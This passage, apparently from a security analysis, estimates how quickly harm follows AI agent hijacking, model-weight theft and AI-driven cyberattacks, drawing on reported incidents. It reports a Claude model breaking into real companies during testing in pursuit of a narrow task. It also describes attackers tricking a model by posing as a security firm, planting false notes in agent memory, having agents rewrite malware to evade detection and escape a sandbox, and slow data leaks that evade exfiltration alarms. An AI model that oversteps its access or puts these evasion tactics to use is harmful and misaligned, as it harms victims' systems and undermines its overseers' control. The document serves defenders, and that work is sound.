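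Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organizations on three occasions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). Anthropic said in a statement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), that the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, it did have internet access. Claude treated the companies it found as part of the exercise and got in through basic flaws such as weak passwords. It picked one company because the name matched that of a fictional company in the test.

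An intruder who hijacks an agent could likewise supply a goal and leave the rest to the model. The attack would then run at machine speed, without pausing for a person to read the results and decide what to do next. A model might also fail to stop when the task becomes harmful. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both its security practices and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so a customer's agent may refuse more often.

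Discovery was far slower. The Anthropic incidents happened in April, and the company did not identify them until months later (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*). InfoQ reports that Anthropic suspended all its tests of offensive cyber skills on July 23 and notified the affected organizations on July 27. Anthropic published its account on July 30. If no one acted before the suspension, detection took between 12 and 16 weeks.

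According to *Claude Breached Production Systems Doing Exactly What CTF Training Taught It* (Callahan, 2026), two of the three organizations never detected the intrusion themselves. They could not start cleaning up until Anthropic told them, four days after it suspended the tests. When an agent has reached someone else's systems, the cutoff time includes the time it takes to warn the victim.

A hijacker would try to pass as a legitimate customer, but these models did not. However, Anthropic believed the tests could not reach the internet, so it had little reason to look for real victims. A company that watches a live agent with access to its bank account should notice harmful actions in less than 12 weeks. Still, the April break-ins show that a developer running a model may not notice what the agent does.

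### Control after the intruder has left

An intruder can also change an agent so that it keeps working for them after they lose access. Many agents store notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or the usual way to do a task. If an intruder adds a false note, for example that copies of all contracts go to a certain outside address, the agent may follow it in every later session. Altered instructions in a public chatbot can affect everyone who uses it, and the section on influence describes one such case.

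Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group of attackers, GTG-10007, whose own system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next. Thirteen of its agents collected material on a schedule, and parts of the operation continued while the operators were away. An intruder who hijacked a company's agent could use it in the same way if it had a memory and a scheduler.

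Suppose an intruder controls an agent for 20 minutes on a Monday and uses it to schedule an export of the customer database every Sunday. On Tuesday the owner notices the intruder's session, ends it and closes the case. The first export still runs on Sunday. The owner would record that the intruder's control ended on Tuesday, but it lasts until someone deletes the scheduled job.

The schedule also gives the owner more time to respond. The intruder was gone within 20 minutes, but the harm would not become irreversible for almost six days, and checking the agent's scheduled jobs on Tuesday would have prevented it. An owner who assumes the incident ended with the session won't use that time to check.

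An agent that writes code can spread an intruder's changes further. Programmers build software from packages, which are bundles of code that many programs share. If a hijacked agent adds harmful code to a package, that code runs on every computer that installs the new version, including computers the agent never had access to. The owner can withdraw the package but can't remove it from other people's computers. At Binance, the malware from the fake interview replaced part of a legitimate development tool on the engineer's computer, and the company's security software did not detect it.

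Intruders also create new credentials so that changing the old ones doesn't lock them out. Anthropic saw affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters do this in victims' cloud accounts. In another scheme, a program on the victim's computer kept sending the thieves new session tokens after the victim reset the old ones. An agent with permission to create accounts or keys can give an intruder the same continued access in a single request.

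Restoring an agent from a saved copy removes all of these changes only if the copy is older than the hijacking. If an owner keeps daily copies of the agent's memory for 30 days and discovers the hijacking after 12 weeks, every copy may contain the false note. The owner then has to inspect the memory line by line or start again with an empty one, and still has to find any keys, scheduled jobs and packages that the agent created elsewhere.

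## Stolen weights: the time to copy them, run them and use them

A developer can revoke a stolen key or cut off a hijacked agent, but it can't switch off a stolen copy of a model's weights, so it has to stop the theft before the copying finishes.

### Four stages and one deadline

A thief has to reach the weights, copy them out of the developer's network, get the copy running and then use it. The table gives rough times for a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes.

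| Stage | Rough time | Does ending the thief's access still help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | None for some employees, weeks or months for most outsiders | Yes |
| Copying them out | 4.4 hours on a fast open connection, 100 days under a strict limit | Yes, until the last part has left |
| Getting the copy running | Days for a well-equipped group, weeks for others | No |
| Using it | Hours to months, depending on the harm | No |

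Only the copying times are calculated. The other times are estimates, and the time to reach the weights varies most. RAND (2024), an American research organization, lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. An employee who already has access can start copying at once, but an outsider usually has to get through several systems first. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours but never reached the weights. The Binance intruders needed about four months to take over the machines they wanted. Labs also keep copies of a model in several places for research, staff use and serving customers, so a thief can target whichever copy is least protected.

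Defenders have until the end of copying to stop a theft, because most of a model is worth far less than all of it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues assume this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) when they estimate a thief's chances. If they are right, an alert on day 98 of a 100-day copy saves the model just as an alert on day 1 would, provided that defenders can cut off the copying in less than two days.

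The thief still keeps any weights already copied. If the developer ends the intrusion on day 80 but overlooks another way in, a thief who returns through it needs only 20 more days to copy the rest, unless the developer has replaced the model in the meantime.

After the weights are copied, the developer can warn others and try to trace the copy. Brown and colleagues found that a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that shows where a copy came from, is effective and takes few resources. The watermark may help prove who lost the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the copy.

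### How long copying takes

The calculation needs only two numbers:

copying time = file size / outbound data rate

Labs don't publish the size of their models, but RAND estimated in 2024 that the largest were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. An unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second would send a two-terabyte file in about 4.4 hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to 20 gigabytes a day, sending the same file would take 100 days.

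A limit gives monitoring more days to catch a thief. If the chance of detection is the same each day, the chance of escaping notice is (1 − daily chance of detection) raised to the power of the number of days.

| Outbound data rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of escaping notice at 1% a day | Chance of escaping notice at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 99.8% | 99% |
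| 200 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 90% | 60% |
| 20 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 37% | 0.6% |

On the open line, copying takes 4.4 hours, so better daily monitoring makes almost no difference. The lab would need an alarm that works within hours. With a cutoff time of 30 minutes, the formula from the first section gives a 15% chance of stopping the copy if detection takes a day on average, and 98% if it takes an hour. These figures cover only the copying stage.

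Brown and colleagues found that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. A lab should therefore base its limit on outgoing data on a much smaller file than the one it stores. If a thief compressed the file to one-tenth of its size, or 200 gigabytes, the lab would have to limit outgoing data to 2 gigabytes a day to make the theft take 100 days.

Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection also underestimates the thief's chance of success. A thief who evades the monitoring one day will often evade it the next, because the blind spot is still there. Suppose half of all thieves face a 2% chance of detection each day and the other half face none. The average is still 1%, but 57% of attempts that take 100 days to copy the weights succeed, instead of 37%. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded intruders, often working for a state)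 go undiscovered for years.

### What outbound limits and alarms can do

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had limited outbound bandwidth to protect its weights. It also introduced two-party authorization, which slows down a dishonest employee by requiring a second person to approve certain actions. Without it, such an employee would be able to steal the weights faster than anyone else.

A limit on outgoing data must leave room for the answers sent to customers. If customers receive 200 gigabytes of text a day, the total limit can't be lower than that, and a thief who used all of it could copy 2 terabytes of weights in ten days. Images, audio and video take up far more capacity than text, so a limit gives better protection on servers that send only text. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic from all servers. If each of 100 servers may send 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who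 controls all of them could copy the same weights in one day.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and hardly noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both sides could be right about different labs, since a lab that sends out mostly text can work under a stricter limit than one that sends out video.

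An intruder who controls the servers may be able to change a network limit set only in software, so RAND recommends building the limit into the hardware to protect against state-backed groups. Network limits don't apply to someone who can plug in a portable drive. Copying all 2 terabytes to a drive that writes a gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. RAND's stricter security levels therefore ban personal devices near the weights.

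Alarms can catch some thieves who stay under the limit. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a statistical alarm for servers that leak data in their responses. The test used four openly available models, all much smaller than a frontier model. Against the simpler of two attacks, the alarm went off every time, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It never went off on normal traffic.

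A busy lab sends 14 responses in a moment. If it checked only one in a thousand, it would have to send about 14,000 to check 14, but that would still take little time compared with the 100 days needed to copy the weights.

The alarm did much worse against a better-informed attacker. At the fastest of three leak rates, it caught every leak on two models within 250 responses but almost none on the other two. It missed nearly all the slowest leaks on every model. The researchers conclude that leaks this slow may delay the theft of a whole model but won't prevent the theft of small secrets. A password is billions of times smaller than a frontier model, and the right one could give the thief a faster way to the weights.

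### Which attackers a lab can keep out

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. For each grade, it defines a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop most attacks of that grade. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry.

| Attackers | Security level | One of the measures that protect the weights |
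|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 | A log of who accesses sensitive data |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | SL2 | Monitoring of all copies on the network |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
| OC4: leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
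| OC5: the most capable states in their top-priority operations | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of the labs' internal security, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic made a similar claim in 2025, when it described its measures as protection against non-state attackers. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, these protections should continue to cover all of Anthropic's models, and the company's recommendations for the industry refer to SL4.

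Other labs' security plans vary. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure …*. The framework reserves SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch rates OpenAI's plans at SL2 or slightly better and sees little reason to think Google's are credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

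A lab at SL3 should assume that a capable state could take its weights. The groups RAND classes as OC4 can each run more than 100 operations a year, so a lab doesn't have to be a state's top priority to become a target. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the people working on this problem don't seem to expect a purely technical solution soon. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what leaders in industry, government and civil society said mattered most. Their top-ranked answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, while special hardware to protect weights came eighth.

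### Running a stolen copy

RAND lists only two things a thief needs after getting the weights: computing power and the model's architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together). It considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much smaller and more employees have to know it. A thief might also be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

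The computing power needed to run a stolen model is fairly easy to get. The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run them. If one chip holds 200 gigabytes, ten chips hold a 2-terabyte model, and two servers with eight chips each leave room for working memory. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost about $1,150 a day. Many companies, universities and governments own that much equipment, and cloud companies rent it out. Two servers would be enough for a small team, but running thousands of agents at once would take far more.

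Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives some idea of how long it takes to get a stolen model running. When commercial models refused to analyze an attacker's commands during the company's investigation of a break-in, it ran GLM-5.2, a large open model, on its own servers. It did this during an emergency, but hosting models is its business and GLM-5.2 is public. A thief has to work without the developer's instructions and perhaps without its software. A few days seems realistic for a rival lab or a well-equipped state, and several weeks for a criminal group that has never run a model of this size.

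Attackers can steal computing power as well as weights. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, of running open models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This would have kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial services. In April 2026 another attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful chips at a victim's expense.

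A thief who runs the model privately also avoids the developer's filters and monitoring. Training builds some refusals into the model, but the thief can remove them with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights to those of openly released models, but says a stolen model may have none of the mitigations.

This weakens the labs' broader safety claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay from August 2025, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for offering the models anyway depends on both filtering the answers and keeping the weights from extremists. The filters offer no protection against someone who has stolen the weights.

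### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage until an equally capable model is free to download. The best open models are some months behind the frontier. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the open models it tested on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks typically scored between its mid-range Sonnet models and its most capable class, Mythos. Researchers say the gap between Chinese and American AI is closing, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

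A strict limit on outbound data helps even when nobody notices the theft, because it leaves the thief less time to use the model before it is out of date. If the gap is six months, a thief who copies a new model in 4.4 hours on its release day has almost all of that time to use it, but one who needs 100 days has less than three months left. If the gap shrinks to three months, the 100-day copy is out of date before it is complete.

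This is less reassuring if the thief takes a model before its release, since the advantage then lasts longer. The gap may also be wider in a particular field, such as biology, than in general ability. A few months is plenty of time to find and use flaws in other people's software. After open models catch up, the stolen copy is still as dangerous, but the theft adds little to what people can already do with open models.

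Some thieves never need to run the model. As soon as the copy is complete, an extortionist can threaten to publish the weights, and publishing them would make the model available to everyone at once.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

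When Google published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in February 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group had still seen no advanced persistent threat group attack a frontier model directly, according to SecurityBrief UK.

By September, Google was reporting thefts of models, though not from the leading labs. Between April and June, its investigators had worked on several extortion cases in which attackers stole companies' own models, prompts and source code. The victims were in North America and Europe and included technology and media companies. SiliconANGLE reports that one group stole drug research and a healthcare company's own model, then threatened to publish both. State-backed spies also sought such material, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. UNC6508, for example, targeted AI research at academic, medical and military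 institutions.

A company's own drug-discovery model is probably much smaller and less well guarded than a frontier model. These cases show that criminals consider models worth stealing, but are weak evidence of how long it would take to steal one from a leading lab.

More recent incidents have come close to frontier models without any report of stolen weights. Intruders broke into Fireworks, which runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. They took datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. At Anthropic, a few contractors used an API key to get unauthorized access to several models for weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview. They took no weights, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.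 (This may be the same incident as the Discord case described earlier.)

If a state had already stolen a frontier model, the public probably wouldn't know. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy who wants to use the model has a strong reason to keep the theft secret, unlike an extortionist, who has to tell the victim about it.

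### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights by training its own model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic prohibits this and says several Chinese companies did it through networks of fake accounts, some opened with stolen cards and keys.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
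|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns lasted the full three months. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic has measured. Stealing the weights over an unrestricted connection would take an afternoon, but Alibaba would have needed about 50 days to collect 151 million exchanges even at its peak of nearly 3 million a day, and it then had to train a model on them.

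Brown and colleagues also note that models made this way typically perform well below the model they learned from. But an incomplete copy can still be useful. In its own research, Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The copy doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards.

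Distillation gains something from each day of access, so a cutoff at any point limits the gain, whereas stopping the theft of weights has a clear deadline, the end of copying. But closing accounts often doesn't end access completely. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

Making a model's answers less useful can work better than banning accounts. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards got in the way, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Banning accounts can't remove what those models have already learned.

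## Cyber harm: what an intruder can do in minutes, hours and days

How quickly an intruder can cause harm in a cyberattack depends heavily on what they have besides the model. Someone with a working password for a company's cloud account may need only minutes to copy a database. Someone who has to break in first usually needs hours, even if AI agents do the work, and a well-defended target can take months. A published attack time therefore means little unless readers know when the timing started, what the intruder had taken by the time it ended, and how much of the work AI did.

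### The first half hour

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they compromised to another, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the criminals began sending data out within four minutes of getting in.

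These figures are measured from when the intruder is already on a machine, so they leave out the time spent breaking in. CrowdStrike links the acceleration to AI, but its average covers criminal intrusions in general. A company that takes 30 minutes to cut off an intruder can't confine the average criminal to one machine, even if the alert comes immediately.

Criminals also pass access to victims' systems to each other faster. Often one group breaks in and hands the access to another, which does the serious damage. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in, which leaves defenders almost no time to respond before the more dangerous group arrives.

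Data theft takes longer than breakout, though it has sped up too. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reports that the average time from first access to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024. In one case in five, it took less than an hour.

### Eight minutes to administrator rights

On November 28, 2025, researchers at the security company Sysdig watched an intruder use a leaked key to gain full control of a company's Amazon cloud account in eight minutes. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) traces the key to publicly readable storage. The key's permissions were limited, but they let the intruder alter a program that ran with administrator rights.

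At that point the victim had lost control of the account but perhaps no data. The intruder then used 19 identities within the account and collected passwords, source code, logs and internal files. In the first minutes, the victim could have locked the intruder out by disabling one key. Later it had to find all 19 identities, including a new administrator account the intruder had created.

The evidence that the intruder used AI is indirect. The intruder produced well-commented code very quickly, tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers and referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark take these as signs that a language model wrote much of the code and helped make decisions.

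The intruder had prepared a tool to issue new credentials for the victim's AI models on request, but the cutoff prevented them from deploying it.

### A database copied in under two minutes

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives the times for another Sysdig case, including the break-in. The attack took place on May 10, 2026, and began at a public notebook server (a machine where people write and run code in a browser).

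| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the server through a known flaw |
| 18:24:14 | Began collecting stored credentials |
| About 18:38 | Left the server |
| 19:26:31 | Used a stolen cloud key for the first time |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to a gateway to the internal network |
| 19:32:23 | Sent the last command to copy the database |

The intruder copied the database, which contained user records, keys and passwords, 113 seconds after logging in to the gateway. The whole attack took about 69 minutes, slightly longer than the "under one hour" Clark gives. The intruder did nothing visible for 48 of those minutes, so an intruder who didn't pause could have finished in about 20 minutes.

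If the defender needed 30 minutes to cut off the intruder, an alert had to arrive by about 19:02, in the middle of the pause, to be useful. The intruder first used the stolen cloud key at 19:26, so an alarm about the key would have come too late. The defender would have had to react to the break-in at the notebook server.

Clark concludes that an AI agent ran the steps after the break-in. It guessed which tables the database contained, used passwords from one command's output in the next, and left a planning note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Clark doesn't identify the model. If it was running on a lab's servers, the lab could have stopped the agent, but the intruder would still have had the stolen credentials and could have continued by hand.

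### Hours: from one token to thousands of credentials

The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, worked at a similar pace against larger victims. In one case they went from one stolen developer token to administrator rights over a victim's whole cloud environment in about three hours. That excludes the time spent finding the token. One affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for similar secrets, which must have taken far longer.

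In another case, an affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an even rate, that is about one set a minute, so cutting off the affiliate after an hour would still have left it with about 60 sets. Each set might have given access to an account at a company unaware of the breach.

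Reporting on the group's largest thefts does not include clock times. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

For roughly three weeks, one attacker used an AI key stolen from a victim's software supplier to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. That is about 15 times as long as the token theft and 168 times as long as the cloud takeover. If the key's owner had noticed after two days that the key was stolen, the attacker would still have had time for an operation as long as either of those.

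Google's investigators found a comparable speed. SiliconANGLE reports that an attacker who had broken into an organization's cloud systems built AI agents there and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, though it isn't clear whether that time includes the original break-in. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate to anyone outside.

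Ready-made tools give the same speed to people who can't build their own. According to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026), hackers have used Artex to break into networks in under three hours. Artex is one of the free AI programs that security teams use to test their own defenses. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. By mid-November, it had attributed one to Russian-speaking hackers, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

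Palo Alto Networks' *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which an attacker used several frontier models at once to get through a company's defenses. This took less than ten hours from the initial break-in, which was through a public connection to the company's software. Palo Alto Networks estimates that human teams would have needed around two weeks. By the end, the attacker had the highest-level passwords and the keys to the company's AI services, and used those services to run further work at the company's expense.

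One defense, a protection against unapproved changes, stopped the agents from planting hidden access in the files that set up the company's cloud systems.

### Days and months: espionage campaigns

Spies usually want to keep their access, so their campaigns last much longer than individual thefts. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, using the company's coding agent against roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group persuaded the model to help by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defenses.

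Anthropic took ten days to investigate, banning accounts as it found them. Two examples from the campaign show how fast the agent worked. It took one to four hours to find a flaw, break in and explore the victim's systems, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours, with five to 20 minutes from the operator. The two stages together took three to ten hours, plus the time needed to collect passwords in between. At ten hours per theft, an account that stayed active throughout the investigation would have had time for 24 thefts in a row.

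The model also slowed the group down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept working while their operators were away, targeted about fifty organizations. Two of its operators were university students. The group stole students' personal data from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

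The group also ran an automated search for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. One workflow, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, or about one every two days. Some may not have been real, though in its own laboratory the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

An intruder who loses access to the model can still exploit any flaw it has already found. If a lab had ended such a search after two weeks, the group would still have had about half of the findings to use later. The product's maker can still prevent the harm by fixing the flaw before the intruder exploits it, and a lab with records of the intruder's prompts could tell the maker what to fix.

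GTG-20006, which Anthropic connects to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took over 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on more than half a million companies, from a government authority in North Africa. It also took mail from at least eight organizations and spent several days analyzing stolen software for a drone's vision system.

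The group used AI at every stage, while the human operator mainly adjusted the automated workflows. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they no longer did. This delays detection for every victim. If the lab cuts off the group's access to the model, the installed malware keeps running, but the group has to do the rewriting itself or switch to another model.

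### What a stronger model can do in 60 hours

The groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report carried out these cyberattacks without using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. An intruder who gains access to either model might do things not seen in the published cases.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher attacked HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

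HAWK was not in use, so the attack harmed no one. But the Discord group had unauthorized access to the same model for at least two weeks, more than five times the 60 hours the attack took. An intruder who found a similar weakness in a system already in use could keep it secret, and ending their access after hour 60 would be too late because they would already know the weakness.

The comparison probably overstates what a typical thief could do, because the researcher knew what to look for and could judge the results. The work also cost about $1,700 an hour, which should trigger an alarm on a small customer's account but could go unnoticed on a large one.

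### Why a 27-hour task doesn't take 27 hours

METR measures a model's abilities by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in November 2026 that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

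The time horizon describes how much work a person can hand to a model, and the model may finish that work much sooner than a person would. In the ransomware case, the human teams' two weeks come to roughly 80 working hours, assuming ten eight-hour days. The agents took less than ten hours, so on that basis they worked at least eight times as fast.

Suppose an attack takes one skilled person 27 hours. The table shows how long it would take under different assumptions.

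| How the work is done | Time on the clock |
|---|---|
| One person, eight hours a day | More than three working days |
| One agent, eight times as fast | 3.4 hours |
| The same speed, with half of the work divided among four agents | 2.1 hours |
| The same four agents, waiting six hours for a sleeping operator's approval | 8.1 hours |

Adding agents speeds up only work that can be divided. If half of the steps have to happen in order, even a thousand agents would need about 1.7 hours. Waiting for human approval can matter more than the speed or number of agents, which is one reason fully automated attacks are worse for defenders even when the model is no more capable.

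A 50% success rate gives defenders some protection, but less if the intruder can try repeatedly. If three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. In practice, the same obstacle may stop all three, and each failure may set off an alarm. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can spread the attempts over many targets, so that no company sees more than one.

The METR tasks are largely software work with no defender trying to stop the model, so a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can carry out half of all 27-hour attacks. But at the current pace the time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, and someone with only a stolen key could then carry out attacks that now need an expert. A lab that bases its response target on what today's models can do should recheck it with each new model.

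### What the clocks leave out

In many of these cases, the intruder started with something that had already taken time to get.

| Case | What the intruder had at the start | Time | How much of the work AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights in a cloud account | A leaked key | 8 minutes | Unclear, but probably much of the code |
| Internal database copied | A public server with a known flaw | 69 minutes | The steps after the break-in |
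| Control of a cloud environment | A developer token | About 3 hours | Not stated for this case |
| Thousands of credentials | Access to a company's cloud, perhaps | Under 6 hours | Scanning, collecting and fixing errors |
| Ransomware attack | An exposed connection to the company's software | Under 10 hours | Nearly everything except the main decisions |
| Login tokens for over 40 companies | Access to their software provider | About 34 hours | Nearly everything |

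A hijacker who has only a stolen AI key may need longer to do the same. If they don't care which company they attack, they may quickly find one with an exposed server or a leaked token, but if they have a particular target, they may have to wait months, as the intruders at Binance did.

The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicize fast attacks. This selection matters less for setting targets than for estimating how often such attacks happen, because a lab should prepare for the fastest realistic intruder anyway.

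The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but nothing novel, CyberScoop reported on November 24, 2026. According to the agency, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The Sysdig cases fit this description, since they involved leaked keys and known flaws. But a company can't count on its suppliers to follow good practice, and the affiliates who took the 2,100 sets of tokens got them from a supplier.

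Fast attacks may also be easier to notice. Google's researchers say that automated tools are faster but less stealthy and leave noisy traces, according to Otto. Amazon executives agree that the tools can leave recognizable traces but say that attackers can still blend in (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

A noisy attack is easier to notice, but if it is also faster, the defender has less time to stop it. Suppose a quiet attack takes ten hours, the defender needs a day on average to notice it, and cutting off access then takes 30 minutes. By the first section's formula, the chance of prevention is 33%. If a noisy attack takes three hours, the defender has to notice it in about six hours on average to have the same chance. The noise therefore makes up for the speed only if someone is watching closely enough to detect the attack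 about four times as fast.

### Destroying data and disrupting infrastructure

An intruder can destroy data as quickly as copy it, and a late cutoff saves less. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent broke into a public server used for building AI applications, then attacked a company's production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases.

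The agent never saved the encryption key, so the attacker couldn't have restored the records even if the victim had paid. The victim could recover them only from its own backups. According to a note in the agent's code, the agent had first copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

Clark gives no total time for the intrusion. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password of unknown origin, so a total would have to include time before Sysdig's records begin. Individual steps were fast. When a login failed, the agent worked out why and sent a correction 31 seconds later.

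The same attacker returned in July 2026 with ransomware that targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent took five minutes and 24 seconds to build a working escape from the isolated environment it had landed in to the underlying machine. Replacing one company-trained model could cost $75,000 to $500,000, and more if the training data was on the same machine. Clark mentions planted text that the agent read during the first campaign, so the server it entered both times may have been a decoy. If so, the times would be good evidence of the agent's speed but weak evidence of how it would do against a defended company.

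Stopping a power station or a water supply probably takes longer than theft or deletion. The intruder has to get from the office network to the machines that control the equipment, learn how that site works and get past its safety systems. Staff may also be able to run the equipment by hand. In the nearest published case, ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes. Anthropic reports the claim but no attempt to use that control.

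Tests on a cyber range, a practice network where people can safely run a complete attack, could give better estimates of how long attacks take. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and took 25 minutes from the first compromise to the theft of data. The simulation ended there, so it didn't measure how long an attack on physical equipment would take. A useful range for infrastructure would need real control systems, active defenders and working safety equipment. Without those, the measured time would be a minimum for a real attack.

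### Estimated time to harm

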